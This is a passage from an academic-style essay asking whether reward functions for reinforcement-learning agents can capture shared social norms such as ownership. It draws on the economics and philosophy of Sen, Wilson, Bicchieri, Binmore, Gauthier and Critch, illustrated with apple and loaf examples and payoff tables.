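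From the total reward alone, the agent could explain why it paid only by saying that paying maximised the reward. Keeping a separate reward for each value helps, and Knoks and Slavkovik prefer a recent design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that does this. But that design ranks the values in a fixed order, so one kind of reason always takes precedence over another. People don't usually treat reasons that way. Someone might break a promise to save a drowning child but keep it when breaking it would bring only a small benefit to a stranger.

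The reason an agent acts on is harder to reward. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that someone who donates to a medical charity because people are dying responds fittingly, while someone who donates because most doctors have brown eyes does not. Likewise, one agent might leave a loaf alone because it belongs to the baker, and another because it expects a penalty. If both see and do the same things, any reward based on their observations and actions will be identical, even if it takes their whole history into account. The designer would have to reward the reasoning itself, as some work on language models does, and would then need to know whether the reasoning an agent gives actually led to its choice. A reward for behaviour also cannot distinguish an agent that follows a private rule against taking loaves from one that also expects everyone else to follow it, unless the two act differently.

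## Whether a shared norm is more than each agent's own preference

Some economists and philosophers hold that an agent with only a private rule against taking loaves does not have a norm, and that adjusting its reward could not give it one. This objection is separate from the formal limits of reward, because it would apply even if the reward function produced perfect behaviour.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

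1. A reward function belongs to one agent. Even if a designer gives every agent the same function, each learns from its own copy.
2. A norm holds among several agents, who can make claims on one another. A baker who owns a loaf can demand it back from a thief, and her neighbours can support her demand.
3. Changing one agent's reward neither creates nor cancels such a claim. If a designer deletes the theft penalty from one agent in a village of a hundred, that agent may start taking loaves, but the baker still owns them. If the designer penalises one agent for touching anything blue, nobody comes to own the blue things.
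4. A norm of ownership is therefore not the same thing as any one agent's reward.

The conclusion follows, because if the norm and the reward were the same thing, changing one would change the other. But the conclusion is modest, because the norm could still consist of the rewards, beliefs and habits of all hundred villagers together, and deleting the penalty from all of them would probably end it. Similarly, English may consist only of what all its speakers know and do, even though it doesn't lose a word when one speaker forgets it.

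Anyone making a stronger version of the objection has to name something that would still be missing if every agent had the right preferences. The two main candidates are a *justification* (a reason why the rule deserves to be followed) and *standing to complain* (the owner's entitlement to object when somebody breaks it).

### Sen's apples and Wilson's private preferences

Economists debated this question long before anyone trained agents on moral rewards. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked the assumption that people always pursue their own interest, and described two ways they depart from it. Someone who acts from *sympathy* feels better when another person does well, so helping raises her own welfare. Someone who acts from *commitment* chooses an option she believes will leave her worse off than an alternative would, for example because she thinks it is right.

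In Sen's example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy calls this unfair. The second asks which apple the first would have taken, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since that is the apple he got.

If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing and the answer is good. But his anger suggests he thought whoever chose ought to take the small apple, and expected the other boy to think so too. Tennant and colleagues' kindness agent resembles a boy who simply likes small apples. It gets its full reward even while a partner raids its store, so nothing in its reward corresponds to a complaint.

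Peacock discusses an account in which the first boy is following a norm, and stresses that for Sen, following a norm involves choosing against one's own preferences. The economist Geoffrey Brennan, however, doubted that the example shows commitment at all.

Sen thought that commitment requires more than one ranking of outcomes. *Rational Fools* proposes *metarankings*, which are rankings of rankings. A person might rank outcomes one way by her own welfare and another way by her moral views, and think it better to act on the moral ranking. Agents with separate values for task reward and violations have something like these two rankings, but the designer decides which takes priority.

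The economist Bart Wilson goes further than Sen. In experiments, people regularly give up money to help or punish others, and many economists explain this by adding social preferences to selfish ones. In *Social Preferences Aren't Preferences*, Wilson (2010) calls this forcing ordinary behaviour to fit a model. He denies that a person's separable, private preferences can represent what the person is doing. His earlier *Language games of reciprocity* (2008) reverses the usual explanation by treating social preferences as a result of the actions of social individuals, not their cause.

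Wilson (2012) concludes in *Contra Private Fairness* that the rules guiding fair behaviour lie in a person's connections to a culture and not in a private utility function. As part of his case, he cites research suggesting that no other language has an exact equivalent of the English word "fair". This is some evidence that ideas of fairness vary with culture, but it doesn't settle where the rules are located, because people could learn a rule from their culture and then each carry a copy of it.

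Wilson's best-known demonstration concerns Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues gave their agents. In the 2019 book *Humanomics*, he and Vernon Smith reproduced the equations but changed "inequity aversion" to "enviousness" in the surrounding text. Martin (2026) points out in *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules* that the passage made as much sense as before, and concludes that Fehr and Schmidt had labelled a departure from selfishness without explaining it.

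Wirt (2026), in *Humanomics, Envy, and Social Behavior*, objects that the new label, "envy", fits only half of the formula, because the second parameter lowers the utility of someone who is ahead, whereas envy involves seeing oneself as inferior. Wilson (2026), in *Humanomics and Its Interlocutors*, replies that the exercise was rhetorical and the relabelling was close enough.

The simulations support Wirt about the second parameter, because agents with a high value for it gave apples away, which people would not call envy. They support Wilson about the first parameter. Agents with a high value for it destroyed their neighbours' apples, but nothing in the formula determines whether an agent that does this to a richer neighbour is envious or objecting to unfairness.

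### Two owners of one apple

The difference between a private rule and a shared one is clearest when two agents have different ownership rules. Suppose each agent loses 10 units of reward whenever it takes something that belongs to the other. One agent's reward function assigns an apple to whoever saw it first, and the other's assigns it to whoever touched it first.

The first-sight agent spots an apple across a field and sets off towards it. The first-touch agent is closer and picks it up. The first-sight agent arrives and takes the apple from the other's basket.

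| Act | Under first sight | Under first touch | Penalty the acting agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first-touch agent picks up the apple | Theft | Permitted | None |
| The first-sight agent takes it from the basket | Recovery of its own property | Theft | None |

Each agent obeys its own rule but is a thief under the other's rule. A designer who checked each agent's record for violations of its own rule would find none. People and language models disagreed in much the same way over the amber in Xiao and colleagues' study.

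If the two agents are alone and have no common rule, there may not yet be an answer to which one is really the thief. If they live in a village that follows a first-touch rule, the first-sight agent is the thief, even if it always follows its own rule. That verdict depends on the village, and nobody could work it out from either agent's reward function, so the case supports the second and third premises.

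The mismatch also leaves both agents worse off. In an example with the Hawk–Dove payoffs used earlier, each agent fights for the apples it owns by its own rule and yields the rest. Both can observe who saw each apple first and who touched it first.

| Saw it first | Touched it first | What happens | Payoff to first-sight agent | Payoff to first-touch agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-sight agent | First-sight agent | Only the first-sight agent fights | 4 | 0 |
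| First-touch agent | First-touch agent | Only the first-touch agent fights | 0 | 4 |
| First-sight agent | First-touch agent | Both fight | −1 | −1 |
| First-touch agent | First-sight agent | Both yield and share | 2 | 2 |

If all four cases are equally common, each agent averages 1.25 per apple. If both followed the same rule, each would average 2, whichever rule it was. Either agent could achieve this by switching to the other's rule.

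The agents' theft penalties prevent them from settling on the same norm. To adopt first touch, the first-sight agent would have to fight for apples that it touched first but the other agent saw first. That would raise its payoff from 2 to 4, but its reward function would subtract 10 for stealing. A moral reward that works well for one agent can therefore keep a group from reaching a shared norm.

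A designer who controls both agents can avoid this by giving them the same rule. They would then behave as if they shared a norm, but only while their rules stayed the same. Neither agent's rule would depend on what the other did or expected.

### A preference that depends on what others expect

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people know about and prefer to follow on two conditions: they expect enough others to follow it, and they believe enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. Someone who would follow the rule whatever others did or thought is following a personal moral rule rather than a social norm.

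She gives agent $i$ the utility

$$U_i(s) = \pi_i(s) - k_i \max_{s_{-j} \in L_{-j}} \; \max_{m \neq j} \big\{ \pi_m(s_{-j}, N_j(s_{-j})) - \pi_m(s),\; 0 \big\}$$

Here $s$ is what everyone does and $\pi_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s material payoff. $N_j(s_{-j})$ is the action the norm prescribes for agent $j$, given the others' actions, and $L_{-j}$ is the set of situations in which the norm applies to $j$. The expression in braces is how much worse off $m$ is because $j$ broke the norm. The two maxima select the largest loss that any violation causes to anyone else, and $k_i$ is how much agent $i$ cares about the norm.

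In the game of the two food stores, the norm is "leave the other's store alone if it leaves yours alone". An agent that raids a cooperator gets 4 and reduces the victim's payoff from 3 to 1, so under the formula its utility is $4 - 2k$. Restraint gives it 3, so it refrains if $k$ is above one half. The victim's utility also falls, to $1 - 2k$, because a violation lowers the utility of everyone who cares about the norm. If both agents raid, the norm does not apply and each gets 2. At $k = 1$ there are two equilibria, one where both leave the stores alone and one where both raid, and which one occurs depends on the agents' expectations.

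Expectations determine whether the deduction applies rather than entering the formula as a term, since an agent whose two conditions fail is left with its material payoff. Agents in norm-augmented Markov games similarly scale each penalty by how strongly they believe the norm is in force.

Unlike a fixed penalty, this account captures how people drop a norm when they see others ignoring it, and how they follow different norms in different groups. It also removes the obstacle in the field, because the first-sight agent would notice that the other agent picks up whatever it reaches first. It would then stop expecting anyone to go by first sight and no longer lose 10 for ignoring that rule, so it could learn the rule that the other agent follows.

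The formula does not distinguish expectations that deserve to be met from expectations that don't. If everyone expects a minority to hand over its apples, the formula treats that the same way as an expectation that people return lost property. Bicchieri recognises that some people comply because they find others' expectations legitimate and some only because they fear punishment, but the formula represents both motives with a single number, $k$.

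The formula also measures a violation by the loss it causes, which is a poor guide to who may complain. If a thief takes a loaf that the baker would have thrown away, the baker's payoff does not fall, so the deduction is zero. Yet the baker still owned the loaf and could reasonably object.

*A Strawson–Lewis Defence of Social Preferences* (2012) gets closer to a complaint. It considers a preference for doing one's part because the other party expects it, and treats that expectation as a basic *reactive attitude*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson's term for responses to other people's conduct such as resentment and gratitude. Each party's preference refers to the other's expectation, and that expectation refers back to the preference. Once this pattern is established, both have sufficient reason not to deviate. The preference still belongs to one agent, but it can't be described without mentioning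 the other, which is much of what Wilson wanted to say about fairness.

### Norms as equilibria

In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore builds on Hume to explain norms without assuming that people have a special preference for following them. He treats a society's norms as an equilibrium of a repeated game, in which each person does best to comply as long as the others do, given how they would respond to a violation. Repeated games usually have many equilibria, and Binmore thinks a sense of fairness evolved because it helped people settle on one without fighting.

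In *Understanding Institutions* (2016), the philosopher Francesco Guala adds rules to this picture by defining an institution as a set of rules in equilibrium. The rules specify what people should do in response to events they can all observe. "Fight if you touched it first, otherwise yield" is such a rule. On this view, the two agents in the field have no institution of property yet, because they respond to different events.

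Part of the appeal of explaining norms by self-interest is simplicity. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (2000) grants that a theory explaining all behaviour this way would have a claim to be simpler than its rivals, but finds that assuming expected-utility maximisation is of limited use in explaining people, who misjudge probabilities and order their preferences inconsistently. Reinforcement learners are trained to maximise expected return, so the assumption suits them better.

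The equilibrium account also explains the third premise. When one villager in a hundred loses its theft penalty, the other 99 still get the most reward by respecting the baker's ownership of the loaf and acting against anyone who takes it. The norm therefore depends on the agents' rewards taken together and persists when any one of them changes.

However, stability doesn't justify a norm. The rule "owner yields, intruder fights" is as stable in the Hawk–Dove game as its opposite, and some of Smit and Santos's learners settled into a pattern in which only the majority benefited from cooperation. Binmore accepts this, because he sees no moral authority above the fairness norms that people have evolved.

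The model also leaves out the owner's standing to complain. It predicts that an owner will fight a thief, but a thief who loses has only made a bad move. Hart illustrated the difference between being obliged and having an obligation with a gunman who orders somebody to hand over money. The victim is obliged to pay, because refusing would be foolish, but has no obligation to pay. An equilibrium can contain both kinds of compliance, and the payoffs need not differ between them. Guala allows normative rules to lower the payoff for breaking them, but this brings back something very like a moral reward.

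### Keeping bargains because it pays to be that kind of agent

An equilibrium based on punishment gives a traveller no reason to leave a loaf alone in a village she will never visit again. David Gauthier tried to give a self-interested reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A *straightforward maximiser* does whatever is best for it on each occasion. A *constrained maximiser* keeps a fair bargain with anyone it expects to keep it too, even when it would gain more by breaking the bargain. With everyone else, it acts as a straightforward maximiser.

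The constraint can pay because agents are partly able to see what others are disposed to do. In the game of the two food stores, let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let $p$ be the probability that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and $q$ the probability that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one and raids its store. In all other encounters both raid and get 2. The expected payoffs are

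$$\text{constrained: } 2 + rp - (1-r)q \qquad \text{straightforward: } 2 + 2rq$$

so being constrained pays when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+r}{r}$$

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only if the probability of recognition, $p$, is more than three times the probability of being fooled, $q$. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, constrained maximisers expect 2.3 and straightforward ones 2.2. If $q$ rises to 0.3, straightforward maximisers do better, expecting 2.3 against 2.25.

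Gauthier's agents behave honestly in a single encounter, and unlike the kindness agents, they don't cooperate with cheaters they can recognise. His theory comes closer than Binmore's to a justification. It requires that the bargain be fair and that nobody bring to it gains made by leaving others worse off. Each party can then see why agreeing serves its own interests.

But a constrained maximiser leaves the baker's loaf alone for its own advantage, because agents of that kind do better. If it took the loaf, it would have failed by its own standards, but it would not owe her anything. It also has no reason to respect those who can offer it nothing. Gauthier acknowledged that animals, for instance, fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

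Derek Parfit and others questioned whether acts are rational just because they come from a useful disposition. An agent may benefit from becoming one that keeps bargains, but when the time comes to keep one, it can still gain more by breaking it. This is a practical problem for a reinforcement learner, because an agent that keeps updating the value of each act will learn to break bargains whenever that brings more reward. Something has to preserve the disposition, such as learning the values of whole strategies, as in Shiravand and André's second study, or an evolved taste too strong to unlearn, as in MacGlashan and colleagues' victims.

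Martin uses the example of a psychopath to show what is missing from an agent that respects property only because doing so benefits it. He asks his students to explain why every exchange is a Coasean bargain for a psychopath. In such a bargain, named after the economist Ronald Coase, one party pays another to settle a conflict over the use of something, whether or not the other had a right to it. Martin imagines someone who is convinced that the coffee in a café is already rightfully his. He sees the price as a bribe, which he pays because seizing the coffee might get him hurt or punished.

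A selfish person can recognise possession, since others have the force to punish taking, but struggles to recognise ownership. A selfish learner that buys an apple because fighting for it would leave it worse off is in the same position. An onlooker could not distinguish it from an honest customer until the shop was unguarded, when it would take the apple without paying.

Martin's own explanation of ownership, which he takes from *Humanomics*, begins with resentment. If I make a spear and you take it, I resent it, and others who see this feel some resentment on my behalf. The group may then settle on a rule that prevents such conflicts. A designer could imitate much of this by rewarding agents for objecting when one agent takes what another has made. The agents would then complain, including on behalf of others, but whether a complaint was warranted would still depend on the rule.

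### Evidence from experiments

Many behavioural economists treat fairness as a preference. Fehr and Charness (2024) define social preferences through an individual's utility function and survey the large literature documenting them. Fehr and Wu consider it largely settled that people have behaviourally meaningful preferences for fairness. They cite choice experiments and evidence that changing activity in particular brain circuits can strengthen or weaken fairness-driven behaviour.

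This evidence rules out the view that people care only about their own payoffs. It bears less directly on Wilson's claim, because he agrees about the behaviour but disputes its explanation. Martin points out that a participant who disliked inequality in general should keep as much money as possible and give it to a charity for the very poor. Instead, people give some to the other participant, who is almost certainly better off than the people the charity would help. They seem to be responding to the person they are dealing with. A defender of social preferences could reply that people dislike inequality only among those in the game, but then the preference depends on a relationship, as Wilson would expect.

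In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) found that participants most often chose the option with fair chances before a lottery was resolved, then switched to the option with the fairer outcome afterwards. This pattern is hard to explain with a preference over final shares.

An invented example shows why this is awkward. A chooser can either toss a coin that gives Ann or Ben 10 and the other nothing, or give Ann 6 and Ben 4 for certain. The chooser prefers the coin because it treats them equally, but once it has landed, she would rather have the certain split, whoever won. These preferences violate the independence axiom, which implies that if the certain split is better than each result of the toss, it is also better than the toss itself.

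The participants might have been inconsistent over time or applying a simple fairness rule to whatever situation they were in. To find out, the researchers looked at how participants planned for each possible result and whether they wanted to commit themselves in advance. They concluded that the most common attitude was a consistent preference for applying simple deontological rules.

This result counts against fairness rewards that score only the final division. It is weaker evidence that norms are shared, because each participant could have been following her own rule, and Andreoni and colleagues describe the result as a preference.

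Complaints provide more direct evidence. In property experiments by Wilson and others, participants produce red and blue goods on a computer and earn money for the goods in their houses. The instructions contain no morally loaded words. Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* quotes a player who proposed that they each make one colour and split the results, and called this the right way. The other player answered that he had been doing that until his partner "started stealing".

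The reply is addressed to the partner and appeals to a standard that both are supposed to accept, as the second premise describes. But the players had grown up with property and the word "stealing", so they did not invent this standard from nothing.

A later experiment by Joy Buchanan and Wilson used goods that one player could copy without depriving another. Participants who had never had protection against copying did not call copying theft. One participant who had protection and then lost it told the others to stop re-selling his colours, or he would stop making any. This was the only explicit objection to copying in the experiment. It may mean that people feel entitled to complain when a rule they have lived under is broken, rather than whenever they lose money. But it is one remark, and the player may only have been bargaining.

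Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, argues that intuitions such as "this is hers" come from two cognitive systems working together, and dismisses explanations based on culturally transmitted norms as ad hoc. One system handles competition over possession and exists in many species. The other handles cooperation that benefits both sides, such as sharing and trade. Boyer applies the model to disputed cases, including squatters, places in a queue and seats on a bus.

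If Boyer is right, people can agree about many cases of ownership because their minds work alike, without first agreeing on a rule. This weakens Wilson's claim that the rules lie outside the individual. Boyer's explanation is less useful for artificial agents, which have no common evolutionary history. The first-sight and first-touch agents disagree because their designers gave them different systems.

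### Martin's questions to Wilson

Martin is sympathetic to Wilson's programme but, among other things, questions whether rule-following explains any more than preference does. Saying that Americans tip more than Europeans because they follow a different tipping norm only redescribes the behaviour. Wilson makes the same complaint about utility functions.

Another question is how people work out which rule applies in a given situation. To answer it, Wilson draws on Adam Smith, who thought that people form general rules by observing others' conduct and its effects. Except for the rules of justice, these rules are vague, so people have to interpret them case by case by imagining how an impartial spectator would judge. Wilson admits that it is hard to observe how they do this.

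The formal models handle this question better than Wilson's answer does. Oldenburg and Tan's learners could infer the rule from their neighbours' behaviour, while Wilson's answer gives the two agents in the field no way to find out whether their neighbours go by sight or touch.

Martin also asks why, if moral sentiments are so powerful, models of buyers and sellers who ignore each other's interests predict markets so well. Wilson answers that sentiments support the rules of property and contract, and that hard bargaining is proper once those rules are in place. Designs that keep a norm separate from the task reward are similar, in that they let an agent pursue its own gain freely within limits. But Wilson's traders recognise the limits as proper, while the agents' limits come from the designer.

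Martin's last question, whether people could choose between rules as well as outcomes, allows for a compromise. He mentions the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who argues that standard utility theory can accommodate duties. In Gaus's procedure, a person first evaluates rules by her normative commitments and then weighs obeying them against her other purposes. A utility function could then describe how strongly a norm motivates an agent, while the norm itself remains separate from that function.

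### Whether very different agents would agree about stealing

If norms are shared among those who recognise them, it matters how widely they could be recognised. Critch (2026) argues in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* that very different intelligent beings would converge on a norm against stealing.

He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination without communication. Two people who must meet in Paris but cannot contact each other will probably both try the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the most obvious answer. Critch asks what would happen if members of all kinds of civilisations had to say whether stealing is good or bad, each trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing broadly, as crossing the resource boundaries of an agent that is capable of coordination, without permission and in a way that upsets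 expectations about who controls what. The argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad". Any group that keeps plans and resources needs some of them to stay stable, and stealing disrupts them.
2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good". A civilisation that openly endorsed theft would have to spend heavily on guarding everything from everyone.
3. Different minds would easily notice this asymmetry.
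4. Each would expect the others to notice it, which makes "bad" the obvious answer to converge on.
5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer that most would give.

Critch uses "bad" to mean only that stealing counts against a plan, not that it is never justified. He also separates recognising a norm from endorsing or obeying it, so a civilisation of thieves could give the same answer as everyone else.

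One objection to Critch's argument is that a civilisation might forbid theft among its members and praise theft from outsiders. Critch replies that such a civilisation already accepts the norm within its own borders, and could understand why larger groups would need it too. Another objection is that he may be projecting human intuitions onto imagined aliens. He answers that he is asking what civilisations need in order to function, not what aliens value, though he grants that the risk is real.

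The choice of population is harder to defend. A reader quoted in the discussion of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* points out that other beings might define success as being a civilisation like theirs. The same reader thinks that Critch gives too little weight to bacteria and to single agents that have consumed their home planet, neither of which needs norms between members as human societies do. Stealing may also be a salient question only for creatures like us. The thought experiment avoids that problem by stipulating that everyone is answering the same question and knows it, but real agents meeting for the first time could not be sure of that.

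Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle the dispute in the field. Both agents already have a rule against stealing. Under Critch's definition, each has upset the other's expectations about who controls the apple, so each could accuse the other of theft while agreeing that theft is bad. They still need to agree on whether seeing an apple or touching it makes an agent its owner. Touch may be the more obvious choice, because bystanders can see who is holding an apple more easily than who noticed it first. But a rule about who may hold an apple does not determine who owns it after the holder puts it down.
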